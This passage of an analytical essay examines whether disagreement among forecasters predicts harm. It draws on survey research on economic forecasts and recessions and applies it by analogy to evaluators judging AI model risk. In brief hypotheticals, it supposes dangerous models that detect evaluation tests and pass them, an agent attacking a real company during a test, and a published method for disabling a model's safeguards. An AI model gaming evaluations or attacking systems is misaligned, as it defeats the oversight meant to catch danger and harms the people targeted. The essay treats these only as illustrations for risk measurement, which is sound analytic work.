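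The spread also varied far more from year to year than the forecasters' own uncertainty. The two mostly rose together, with correlations of 0.71 for output and 0.53 for inflation when the horizons were pooled, but the relationship was loose. An extra point of spread went with only about 0.2 points more uncertainty, and at the shortest horizon the correlations were slightly negative, though indistinguishable from zero. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested one reason for this. When the future is unusually unclear, forecasters have more to lose from making an unusual forecast that turns out wrong, so they may keep their forecasts close together. If AI evaluators behave the same way, their spread could narrow just when they are most worried about being wrong.

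### Common shocks

In 2010 the economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Simon Sheng worked out what the spread leaves out. Their result is

**forecast uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of common shocks.**

*Disagreement* here is the variance of the forecasts around their average. It arises because forecasters have different information, models and judgment. A *common shock* is a surprise that moves every forecaster's error by the same amount. It leaves the distances between the forecasts unchanged, so it cannot show in their spread beforehand.

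Suppose five evaluators expect a model to cause 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 incidents in a year. Their average forecast is 10, and their disagreement, measured as the variance of the forecasts, is 2. Then someone publishes a method for disabling the model's safeguards, and the model causes 15 incidents. The evaluators' errors are 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so their average squared error is 27. This equals the squared error of the average forecast, 5² = 25, plus the disagreement of 2. Nobody could know the 25 before the year began, so Lahiri and Sheng's formula replaces it with the variance that forecasters expect common shocks to have.

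The spread works as a proxy for uncertainty only while the expected variance of common shocks is stable. If that variance stays at 1 and disagreement rises from 2 to 5, uncertainty rises from 3 to 6, and the spread correctly shows an increase. If disagreement stays at 2 while the variance jumps from 1 to 16, uncertainty rises from 3 to 18 but the spread doesn't change, even though this is when a reader most wants a warning.

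The inflation of the 1970s is a real example. In Zarnowitz and Lambros's survey, which covers 1969 to 1981, most forecasters underestimated inflation. Forecasts made four and a half quarters ahead were too low by an average of 1.2 points, while the spread between forecasters averaged 0.7 points.

Common shocks accumulate between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast for 2050 is exposed to far more of them than a forecast for next month. This alone would make the spread a worse proxy for uncertainty at long horizons, yet Zarnowitz and Lambros found it furthest below stated uncertainty at the shortest one. This is possible because disagreement also grows with the horizon, and in their data it grew faster than the forecasters' own uncertainty. In any case, the spread on a question about next month is not comparable with the spread on a question about next year. A related problem is that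 the spread on a question with a fixed deadline may shrink as the deadline approaches because less can still happen. Rich and Tracy avoid this by using forecasts that always look one year ahead.

Rich and Tracy also tested whether the proxy works better in calm periods, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2017. A little over 40 forecasters answered in a typical quarter, giving both single forecasts and probabilities for growth, inflation and unemployment. Rich and Tracy compared each person's uncertainty with how far that person's forecast was from the others, and found a relationship too small to matter both before and after the global financial crisis. Some forecasters were consistently less sure than others, while disagreement rose and fell with events.

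This is evidence against the proxy even in calm conditions, but it doesn't settle the question. Rich and Tracy left out the growth forecasts from early 2009, the worst of the crisis, because the survey's lowest band was "−1% or less". Many forecasters had put most of their probability there, which made them look more certain than they were. Rich and Tracy also describe a study of the Bank of England's survey, which found that disagreement and uncertainty did rise together at the start of the crisis and concluded that only large movements in disagreement are informative. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI evaluators.

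Researchers also disagree about how to measure the uncertainty of an *average* forecast. The usual method uses the past errors of the average, in which individual mistakes largely cancel. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that this is too optimistic for a policymaker, who should use the uncertainty of a forecaster drawn at random from the panel, which includes the disagreement among forecasters. In the example of the five evaluators, the average missed by 5 incidents and a typical evaluator by about 5.2. An official who acts on the average faces the 5-incident error, so the usual method is not obviously wrong. But officials judging an AI model often have only two or three opinions, so the paper's measure suits them better because individual mistakes are less likely to cancel.

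### Finding where the disagreement lies

Evaluators may disagree because they expect a model to have different abilities or because they expect different consequences from the same abilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated two similar sources of disagreement in forecasts of the American economy. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic outcomes four times, once overall and once under each scenario. On some questions, participants gave low, middle and high figures for the overall and rapid-progress forecasts, and the researchers used these to estimate each person's full distributions. For this analysis, they merged the slow and moderate scenarios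 into one alternative to the rapid scenario.

The method first separates variance between the scenarios (growth is higher if AI progress is rapid) from variance within each scenario. It then divides each of those parts into each forecaster's own uncertainty and differences between forecasters.

Karger and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both allow a standard deviation of 0.9 points around the rapid forecast and 0.6 around the other. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Average growth in the rapid scenario is 7.6%, nearer to A's figure because A thinks the scenario more likely, and average growth otherwise is 2.24%. The variance between scenarios is then

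0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.4,

out of a total of about 6.0, or 89%.

Most of that 89% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about whether rapid progress will happen. Rapid progress is a yes-or-no event, so the formula from earlier gives a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Of this, 0.165 is the forecasters' individual uncertainty and only 0.0225 is the difference between their probabilities of 40% and 10%. As shares of the total variance, individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 78% and disagreement about it for 11%. Within the scenarios, individual uncertainty accounts for another 8% and disagreement for 3%. Disagreement therefore makes up only 14% of the total variance, even though the two forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress differ by a factor of four.

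The real forecasts looked different. Among all the experts, meaning the economists and AI specialists together, the scenarios overlapped so much that variance between them never exceeded about 5%. Disagreement over how likely rapid progress was contributed at most 0.5%. Differences between forecasters *within* the scenarios accounted for much more:

| Outcome | Share of variance, 2030 | Share of variance, 2050 |
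|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 15.5% | 26.3% |
| Labour force participation | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| Median household income | 9.4% | 32.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 14.7% | 27.8% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 15.9% | 18.7% |

For GDP growth in 2030, about 16% of the variance came from disagreement about how the economy would perform at a given pace of AI progress, and nearly all the rest came from individual uncertainty. For labour force participation in 2050, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, about 52% came from disagreement. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

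The balance depends on who is forecasting as well as on the question. In forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, differences within scenarios made up 25% of the variance among superforecasters, 40% among economists and 62% among AI specialists. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found a roughly even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty. No single ratio is likely to hold for all expert judgments of AI.

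Some features of the method affect these figures. Each scenario combines progress in research, programming and robotics, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may picture different technologies, and the resulting gap counts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because respondents' written reasons were fairly consistent. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, but it can't matter much for growth in 2030, since economists' median forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. The researchers also had to drop forecasts that contradicted one another, including 24% of the AI specialists' forecasts for labour force participation in 2050. They also capped the extremes of the growth distributions at 10%, although some experts expected much faster growth. The cap keeps a few people from dominating the result but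 removes part of the spread that a warning signal would use.

These results concern the economy, and the percentages don't measure the danger of a particular model, but the method would suit that question well. Suppose two evaluators both put the chance of a serious break-in at 8%. The first thinks the model is 80% likely to be able to break into a well-defended network, but that a model with that ability has only a 10% chance of causing such an incident. The second puts the ability at 10% and the chance of an incident, given the ability, at 80%. Both assume there is no risk without the ability. Their overall forecasts have no spread. If a test then shows that the model has the ability, the first forecast rises to 10% and the second to 80%. This 70-point gap opens although no incident has occurred and neither evaluator has changed their view of what the ability would lead to. Asking each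 evaluator for both probabilities would have revealed the disagreement from the start.

### When a report gives only a median

"The median evaluator put the risk at 10%" describes the panel that answered 1, 5, 10, 20 and 64%, but it would also describe five people who all said 10%. A reader who has only the median should first ask for the individual answers, without names if necessary. If the organisation won't release them, the reader should ask for the lowest and highest answers, the quartiles and the number of evaluators. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist gave the slow scenario a 38% chance, but a quarter of the economists gave it less than 17% and another quarter more than 60%. The average also helps, since an average of 20% with a median of 10% means that at least one estimate is far above the median.

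Readers should also ask for each evaluator's own range, because the individual answers alone do not show whether the panel is confident. If a report gives a range around the median, its meaning depends on how the organisation calculated it. For growth in 2030, the median economist's range was 1.0% to 4.0%, with a one-in-ten chance that growth would fall below it and a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed it. That range reflects a typical economist's uncertainty but leaves out the disagreement among economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' distributions, the range was 0.7% to 4.6%, more than a quarter wider.

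Finally, if the forecast depends on an uncertain ability or safeguard, the reader should ask what the evaluators would forecast if the ability were present or the safeguard failed. A report without this information may still have the right median, but it gives no basis for saying whether the evaluators agree.

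## Why disagreement could come before harm, or after it

Whether disagreement among evaluators comes before harm or after it depends on why they disagree. If one evaluator has found a real danger that the others haven't heard about, disagreement should increase before an incident. If they disagree about what an incident meant, disagreement can increase only afterwards. Some disagreements are unrelated to when incidents happen, and an incident can also surprise a panel that was in complete agreement. Researchers developed most of these explanations for disagreement among investors, economic forecasters or other groups, so applying them to evaluators of AI models is conjecture.

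### One evaluator has evidence that the others lack

Suppose three evaluators each put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. One of them then runs a test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by four gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. The other two haven't seen the result and stay at 10%, so the estimates differ by 21 points before any harm has occurred. If the tester shares the result and the others accept it, all three move to 31% and the disagreement ends.

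The model is as dangerous after the gap closes as it was before. Someone who watched only the spread would see a warning appear and then vanish, just as all three evaluators became worried. The average would be a better guide here, since it rises from 10% to 17% to 31%.

When evaluators disagree because one of them has private evidence, harm can be more likely than their average estimate suggests, but only if that evaluator is more worried than the others. For example, if three evaluators put the risk at 10%, 10% and 31%, the average is 17%, but the best estimate from their combined evidence is 31%. If the members of a well-informed panel all said 17%, the average would be the same but the risk would be lower.

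A test can also lower the estimate of risk. Suppose this one is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, it would be negative for 20 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones. After a negative result, the tester's estimate that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.7% (20 out of 740). The other evaluators' estimates stay at 10%, so the average is now too high.

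The gap in log-odds is equally wide after a positive or a negative result, because the tester's odds rise or fall by the same factor of four. An analyst who measured the spread in log-odds and ignored its direction would therefore flag all 1,000 models. In percentage points, the gap is 21 points after a positive result and 7 after a negative one. If the analyst flagged only the 260 models with the larger gap, 180 of them would still be harmless, so about 69% of the warnings would be false alarms.

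Outsiders can see this signal only if the evaluator records a changed judgment before the others learn of the evidence, and the harm comes later still. That may be rare. A tester who finds something alarming will probably tell colleagues quickly, perhaps within hours. If the company keeps the result confidential, it may keep the tester's judgment confidential too. The signal is most likely to become public when evaluators can publish their conclusions but not all of their evidence.

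It is also unclear how much disagreement comes from private evidence. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, studied monthly forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, made by 26 forecasters on average. Private knowledge about today's economy should matter most for near-term forecasts, since less than a third of its effect would remain after two years. Yet their measure of disagreement about growth averaged 0.42 for forecasts made 24 months ahead and 0.07 for those made one month ahead. They concluded that the forecasters differed mainly in their starting beliefs or their models of the economy.

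Investors may be different. In *Why Don't We Agree?*, Cookson and Niessner (2020) examined opinions on a social media platform where users stated their approach to investing. They attributed disagreement among users with the same approach to different information, and disagreement between approaches to different interpretations. Each accounted for half of the total. The method assumes that people with the same approach interpret news alike, which can only be roughly true.

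Private evidence probably matters more for AI models than for the economy. Economic forecasters mostly work from the same official statistics, while evaluators have very unequal access to a model. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement about AI models comes from this unequal access.

### The most optimistic developer acts

Disagreement can also help to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts if they estimate that the action's value is positive. The action therefore happens if the most favourable estimate is positive, and that estimate is usually too favourable. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought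 a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, but only one had to believe that it would do little harm.

Suppose that five developers could each release a model of the same kind, and that its true danger is one unit above the limit for a safe release. Each developer's estimate equals the true danger plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. A developer releases the model if its estimate is below the limit.

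If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5, a developer has to be wrong by at least two standard deviations to think the model safe when it is too dangerous. The chance of that is about 2.3% for a single developer, and the chance that at least one of the five makes the mistake is 1 − 0.977⁵, or about 11%. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance rises to 15.9% for a single developer and to 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%, for at least one of the five.

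| Who decides on the release | Chance of a mistaken release, error 0.5 | Chance of a mistaken release, error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 2% | 16% |
| Any one of five developers | 11% | 58% |
| At least three of five developers | 0.01% | 3% |

The developers' estimates are right on average in both columns, and only their spread differs. This is a direct argument that a wider spread makes harm more likely when the average stays the same. On this argument, disagreement comes first, then the release, then the harm. But only disagreement among those who can release such a model matters. A split among surveyed academics or outside testers would be a warning only if the developers were split in a similar way.

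Developers' errors are probably not independent, because developers use many of the same tests and read the same research. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 58% would fall to about 41%. If all the developers made exactly the same error, it would fall to 16%, the figure for a single developer. The spread would then be zero, but a mistaken release would still be quite possible.

One developer also cannot always act alone. If three of the five had to agree, the 58% would drop to 3%. Bostrom and colleagues also find that majority voting works well. Where voting is impractical, they suggest that each member require a margin of safety before acting, since a member's decision to act matters only when everyone else has decided against it. In their example, four people who cannot communicate should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above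 zero.

If every party has a veto, a safe model can be blocked by mistake. With five parties and an error of 1, a model one unit below the danger limit has a 58% chance of being blocked. Wide disagreement would then tend to come before delays and cancelled releases, with fewer incidents. A researcher testing whether disagreement predicts harm therefore has to know who could release the model and who could stop it.

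Not every lone actor does harm. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it was wrong to do so. They accept that such acts may have done more good than harm overall, though people may also remember the successes better than the failures. A rule that treated disagreement as a warning would give false alarms in the cases that turned out well.

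Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a drug researcher can safely propose a doubtful molecule because later testing exists to catch side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and in 2016 described future AI as all three. If so, the case for treating disagreement as a warning should weaken as governments get better at stopping dangerous releases.

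The developer who acts first is not necessarily the more optimistic one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, a developer that considers itself safer than its rival becomes more willing to go first as the catastrophe it fears gets worse. The paper presents this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is distrust of a rival rather than a mistake about the technology. Two developers could agree completely about how bad a catastrophe would be and still race, so comparing their judgments of its severity would give no warning.

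### Evaluators read the same incident differently

Suppose that two evaluators each put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and that during a test an agent running the model attacks a real company. The first evaluator thinks such an attack is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, and raises the estimate to 31%. The second blames the test set-up, which gave the agent internet access it should not have had. This evaluator thinks a harmless model would have been just as likely to attack, and keeps the estimate at 10%. The evaluators agreed until the incident, so their disagreement is a lagging signal.

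Both evaluators already have the same facts, so exchanging evidence won't resolve their disagreement. It may last until someone finds out why the attack happened, perhaps by repeating the test without internet access.

There is good evidence from finance that professionals interpret the same news differently. Most models of share trading had assumed that everyone interprets it the same way. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, compared trading volumes with share returns around public announcements and found that the pattern did not fit this assumption. Brokerage analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts did not fit it either.

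Bamber, Barron and Stober (1999), in *Differential Interpretations and Trading Volume*, used analysts' revisions after quarterly earnings announcements to measure how differently the analysts had interpreted the news. Their results support Kandel and Pearson's argument about trading that occurs with only small price changes. The price should rise if every investor reads an announcement as good news, but if half read it as good and half as bad, they can trade heavily with one another while the price hardly moves.

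These studies show that public news can cause disagreement, but not that the disagreement predicts further trouble. AI incidents probably leave even more room for interpretation than earnings announcements, which companies publish regularly and in a familiar format.

An evaluator can reasonably dismiss a report of an incident. When people don't know how reliable a report is, they have some reason to doubt it more if it contradicts what they expected. For example, an evaluator who already thought a model had a 40% chance of being dangerous may accept a report of an attack, while one who put the chance at 1% may suspect a faulty test. Their disagreement existed before the incident and grows afterwards, so it can be partly a leading signal and partly a lagging one.

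The spread can grow even when evaluators interpret an incident in the same way. Suppose two evaluators put the probability that a model is dangerous at 1% and 10%, and both think an attack is four times as likely if it is. After an attack, their estimates rise to 3.9% and 31%, so the gap grows from 9 to 27 percentage points but stays the same in log-odds. A study of differing interpretations should therefore measure the spread in log-odds, since a wider gap in percentage points may not reflect any difference in interpretation.

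Some incidents should bring evaluators closer together. An evaluator who said that a model could not break into a well-defended network will find that claim hard to defend once the model has done so. If disagreement comes from interpreting incidents differently, it should therefore widen mainly after ambiguous incidents, such as those in which a test went wrong. The dispute may still precede a later incident if the evaluator who estimated 31% was right about the attack and nobody fixes the problem.

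The lowest and highest estimates here are 10% and 31%, as in the example of private evidence, so those two numbers alone cannot show which explanation is correct. A reader also needs to know when each evaluator gave their estimate and what they had seen by then. If the estimates came before the incident, differing interpretations of it cannot explain the gap. If they came afterwards, someone could show each evaluator all of the other's evidence and ask again. If the gap then closes, it probably came from different information, but a gap that remains is harder to explain because the evaluators may also interpret the newly shared evidence differently.

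### Everyone has the same blind spot

Evaluators who rely on the same flawed evidence can agree and all be wrong, so their estimates stay close together until the incident happens. A better test might reveal this shared blind spot, because it already exists when the evaluators make their judgments, whereas a common shock comes after the forecasts.

Even a small chance of a shared failure makes agreement much less reassuring. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an evaluator's test clears 90% of harmless models and mistakenly clears 30% of dangerous ones. If five evaluators test a model independently and all clear it, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.05%. Now suppose 5% of dangerous models detect the test and pass as often as harmless models do. After five clearances, that chance is about 0.6%, or 13 times as high. Adding five more evaluators with the same kind of test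 lowers it only to 0.55%.

Unanimous agreement can be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Witnesses often make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers suggests that something about the line-up pointed them to the suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has this flaw, the probability of guilt is highest after five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

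That argument applies to AI only when a question is hard enough that independent evaluators should sometimes disagree. It isn't suspicious if ten evaluators agree that a pocket calculator is harmless, but if all ten give the same probability for a new kind of cyberattack, they may well have relied on the same source.

This explanation needs testing because anyone can use it after an incident that nobody predicted. A researcher could check whether the evaluators really did depend on the same evidence, and whether someone outside the panel had already reported the problem. A narrow spread alone doesn't prove the explanation, since evaluators presumably agree about most harmless models too. But it does mean that a warning rule based on disagreement will miss incidents of this kind.

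### Disagreement that never goes away

Some evaluators may be more worried than others about every model. Patton and Timmermann found lasting differences of this sort among economic forecasters. Each year they ranked the forecasters by optimism and divided them into thirds. If a forecaster's position depended only on passing news, anyone in a given third would have about a 33% chance of being there again the next year. For growth forecasts made up to a year ahead, forecasters in the most optimistic third had a 63% chance of staying there, and those in the most pessimistic third had a 45% chance. For forecasts made more than a year ahead, both figures were above 50%.

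Suppose one AI evaluator starts with a 5% probability that any new model is dangerous and another starts with 25%, because they disagree about how hard AI is to control. The gap is 20 points whether or not an incident is coming, and shared evidence may not close it soon. Evidence ten times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one moves them to 34% and 77%, which is further apart in percentage points. Evidence of danger has to be very strong to bring them together. If it is 1,000 times as likely to come from a dangerous model, they reach 98.1% and 99.7%.

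Lasting differences in outlook can still produce disagreement that varies over time. Patton and Timmermann found that forecasters disagreed more about growth in recessions, when they seemed to rely more on their own starting beliefs. If AI evaluators do the same when the evidence is confusing, their existing differences would become more visible at those times, which may or may not come before an incident.

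Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, see persistent disagreement as a worrying sign. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for work on modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every Manhattan Project scientist would have called global thermonuclear war a serious risk of catastrophe.

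They acknowledge that immaturity usually makes a technology safer, because people can't build a powerful device until they understand it. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were far from being able to build a nuclear bomb. In their view, AI is an exception because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding how they work. They also accept that disagreement does not prove their thesis, and tell readers to judge the arguments themselves.

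The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker than it looks. The near-unanimity is a guess by the people making the comparison, and it concerns the consequences of a war, while AI experts disagree about how systems that don't yet exist will behave. But it is reasonable to make the broader point that nobody should be very confident a technology is safe if the people who know most about it can't agree on how it works.

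Even so, no one can predict from a field's immaturity when harm will happen. A field can remain immature for decades, and its experts can be just as divided in a year without incidents as in a year with several. Immaturity also can't help predict which model will cause the harm, since it affects every model built with the same methods. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everyone should be more cautious about all such models, but an official couldn't use the disagreement to decide which release to delay.

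### Predictions before, during and after an incident

Wide disagreement before an incident is equally consistent with private evidence, an optimistic developer and lasting differences among evaluators. To rule out lasting differences, a researcher would also have to check whether the evaluators disagreed just as much about models that caused no incident. In the table, "during" means the first days after an incident becomes public.

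| Cause | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Spread widens when one evaluator learns something, and narrows if the others learn it too | Worried evaluator's estimate stays high and the others begin to catch up | Spread narrows if the incident confirms the evidence |
| Optimistic developer | Spread is wide among the developers able to release the model | Spread is still wide | Spread probably narrows as the optimist's estimate of the danger rises |
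| Differing interpretations | Spread is no wider than usual | Spread begins to widen | Spread stays wide until someone establishes the cause |
| Shared blind spot | Spread is narrow and every estimate is too low | Estimates rise together | Spread stays narrow unless evaluators interpret the incident differently |
| Lasting differences | Spread is wide for every model | Estimates may change, but evaluators keep the same order | Spread stays about the same in log-odds |

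## What disagreement among economic forecasters shows about recessions

Recessions offer the best-documented test of whether disagreement comes before trouble or after it. The quarterly survey that Zarnowitz and Lambros used, now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters, still runs and covers American banks, consultancies and research centres. Respondents are anonymous, but each has a code, so researchers can follow each forecaster over time. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, counted seven between 1968 and 2019.

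Economists have good reason to look beyond the average forecast. Kakar's *Does a wider distribution of forecasts predict negative GDP growth?* cites International Monetary Fund research that found economists failed to predict 148 of 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014.

### Does the spread widen before a recession?

*What does forecaster disagreement tell us about the state of the economy?* (Bürgi and Sinclair, 2021) tests this most directly. It begins with a simple model in which disagreement rises before and during recessions. Disagreement here is the part of uncertainty that Lahiri and Sheng separated from common shocks.

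In a hypothetical panel, ten forecasters all expect growth of 2% until one changes their forecast to −2%. The average falls only to 1.6%, which still isn't a recession forecast, but the standard deviation jumps from 0 to 1.2 points. It peaks at 2 points when five expect a recession and returns to 1.2 when nine do. The spread can therefore rise sharply before the average falls much, but a reader who sees only the spread can't tell whether one forecaster expects a recession or nine do.

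Bürgi and Sinclair then applied the idea to the survey data using a *dynamic probit*. A probit multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and uses the normal distribution to turn the total into a probability. A dynamic probit also includes the recent past, typically whether the economy was already in recession. With invented weights, the total might be −2, plus 0.5 for each point of disagreement, plus 2 if last quarter was a recession. In an expansion, one point of disagreement gives a total of −1.5 and a 7% chance of recession, and two points give 16%. If a recession is already under way, one point gives 69%. Without the recession term, disagreement would appear to predict the later quarters of recessions that had already begun.

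They found that increases in disagreement helped predict American recessions in years not used to fit the model. They fitted the model once to data through 1987 and once to data through 1995, and judged it by how well it balanced correct warnings against false alarms. Adding the average forecast alongside disagreement made no noticeable difference. Disagreement about unemployment followed a similar but weaker pattern, while disagreement about inflation had no regular link with recessions.

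This is evidence that disagreement is a leading signal, but even this long survey covers few recessions. The United States had only three between 1988 and 2019, and only two after 1995. Also, if the average forecast adds no predictive information beyond disagreement, the two may contain much the same information, and someone who already has the average might gain little from measuring disagreement.

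Kakar's regressions address that question, because some of them hold the average fixed. They use the survey from 1968 to 2019, a period with 26 quarters of falling output, and estimate how much the chance of such a quarter rises when the standard deviation of the forecasts is one point higher:

| When forecasters made the forecast | Increase in the chance of falling output (points) | Increase with the average held fixed (points) |
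|---|---|---|
| In the same quarter | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| One quarter ahead | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| One year ahead | 5.7 | 6.3 |

At the two shorter horizons, about a third to a half of the spread's effect disappeared once the average forecast was held fixed. When Kakar added an indicator for whether the average forecast was below zero, that indicator predicted falling output and the spread no longer did. The average forecast never predicted a fall in output a year ahead, which may be why the spread's effect survived at that horizon.

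At a horizon of one year, the economic evidence gives some support to the harm claim that trouble is more likely when forecasters disagree, even if their average is the same. But the effect is small. Output fell in about 13% of quarters, and an extra point of spread raises that to about 19%, so roughly four in five warnings would be false alarms. Kakar also fitted the regressions to the whole period at once, so the results are little evidence of how well anyone could have used them at the time.

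Kakar infers that forecasters sense trouble but fear for their reputations if they predict a downturn that never comes. The regressions don't test this. The forecasts for quarters in which output fell were also hardly more lopsided than the others, which counts against the idea that a few bold pessimists leave the consensus first, as in the made-up panel.

### A test with the figures available at the time

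Legerstee and Franses (2010), in *Does Disagreement amongst Forecasters have Predictive Value?*, set a harder test by asking whether disagreement about an economic series improved forecasts of that series. They took five series from the same survey: industrial production, national output in current dollars, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation and by the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecasts, and also tried the number of respondents.

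Their main tool was a *regime-switching model*, which assumes the economy moves between two states, each with its own equation. Nobody observes the state directly, so the model estimates the probability of each. In one version, disagreement affects the chance of a switch. If forecasts begin to diverge, the model can start using the equation for turbulent times before output has fallen.

To imitate real conditions, Legerstee and Franses refitted each model 40 times, each time on 124 quarters of data as published at that date. They then forecast the figure for the quarter in which the forecasters were answering, so any warning would have come weeks or months ahead at most.

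For industrial production, the model fitted to the full period moved into its second state when the standard deviation of the forecasts rose above about 1.1 points. In that state, production fell on average, and the variance of the model's errors was about 2.2, compared with 0.6 in the first state. The second state often but not always occurred around recessions.

Accounting for disagreement improved accuracy only slightly. Over the 40 quarters, the disagreement model's typical error was 0.945 points, compared with 0.959 for the best of seven models that ignored disagreement. The plain average of the survey forecasts did better than both, at 0.916. Over 60 quarters, the disagreement model had a lower error than the plain average (0.844 versus 0.857), but the difference was not statistically significant. For inflation, no model beat the plain average.

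The number of respondents did better than the standard deviation in the 40-quarter test, with an error of 0.882. The model switched state when fewer than about 27 people responded, and production was less volatile at those times, possibly because more firms produce forecasts when the economy is volatile. But participation had also dropped in the years before the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over the survey in 1990 and recruited new members, so the number of respondents partly reflects how well the survey was run.

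Luck may explain some of these successes. Legerstee and Franses estimated 249 models for each series, although they compared only those that used one past value. Different measures of disagreement performed best in different tests. In the 2010 draft, they nevertheless conclude that disagreement "has predictive power indeed", while acknowledging a lack of robustness. In the journal version, which has the same title, Legerstee and Franses (2015) make the weaker claim that disagreement can signal coming changes "in some situations". The draft's results support the weaker claim better.

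### What happens during recessions and booms

The evidence that forecasters disagree more *during* recessions is much stronger. *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) used monthly forecasts from October 1989 to October 2006, typically from 15 to 35 forecasters per country. The interquartile range of forecasts for output, consumption, investment and unemployment was about 40% wider in recessions than at other times. It was 44% wider for output alone and about 20% wider for inflation. France showed no such pattern for output.

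These studies compare months inside and outside recessions, so they establish a coincident signal but can't show whether the spread began to widen before the recession. Dovern and colleagues do mention a study of Germany by Döpke and Fritsche, which found wide disagreement both before and during recessions.

They also found large changes in disagreement that were unrelated to recessions. Disagreement about inflation was about 25% lower after 1998 than before, and about 35% lower where the central bank was independent. A fixed threshold for disagreement chosen in 1990 would have become steadily harder to reach, even if the risk of recession had stayed the same.

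Patton and Timmermann also found wider disagreement in recessions. They compared the spread of forecasts with the extra interest that riskier companies pay to borrow, which rises in downturns and ranged from 0.55 to 3.38 percentage points in their sample. They estimate that the standard deviation of growth forecasts is about 48% larger when that extra interest is at its highest than at its lowest, close to the G7 figure.

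Patton and Timmermann suggest that forecasters in a downturn fall back on their own starting beliefs, but the estimate behind this explanation is only weakly significant. If the explanation is right, the downturn causes the disagreement, and the spread of forecasts will lead a recession only when the news becomes hard to read before output falls. The Overcoming Bias post *Disagreement Is Far* objects that Patton and Timmermann ruled out only differences in the latest news. Forecasters may also have different background information that leads them to prefer different models. This is a fair objection to the pair's explanation, but such background information would presumably change slowly too, so it would not make the spread a more timely signal.

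Disagreement can also widen because the economy is doing well. Zohar (2021), in *Cyclicality of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, found no overall correlation between American forecasters' disagreement about growth and growth in the previous quarter. Outside recessions, however, disagreement tended to be higher after a quarter of faster growth. Zohar's explanation is that busy firms learn from their own sales and investments, and because each learns something slightly different, their opinions diverge. In quiet times, they all rely on the same public figures.

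This is compatible with the G7 result if the spread is wide in recessions and strong expansions and narrow in between. But it means a boom could falsely trigger a warning rule based on disagreement. *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Doelp, 2023) shows that disagreement about growth spiked outside recessions, most visibly in the 1980s.

Doelp used nine economic series from 1985 to 2017 to compare the survey's accuracy with that of a simple model that extrapolates from the last observed value. His main result was that in 56 of 144 tests, the survey's accuracy relative to the model improved by a statistically significant amount as disagreement rose. Few of those tests concerned growth in output, and both methods may have become less accurate as disagreement rose. Still, disagreement among experts is not a reason to replace their average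 with an extrapolation from the past. Legerstee and Franses's model for industrial production supports this, since in its turbulent state it gave slightly more weight to the survey average and none to the previous quarter's growth.

### When uncertainty rises and disagreement falls

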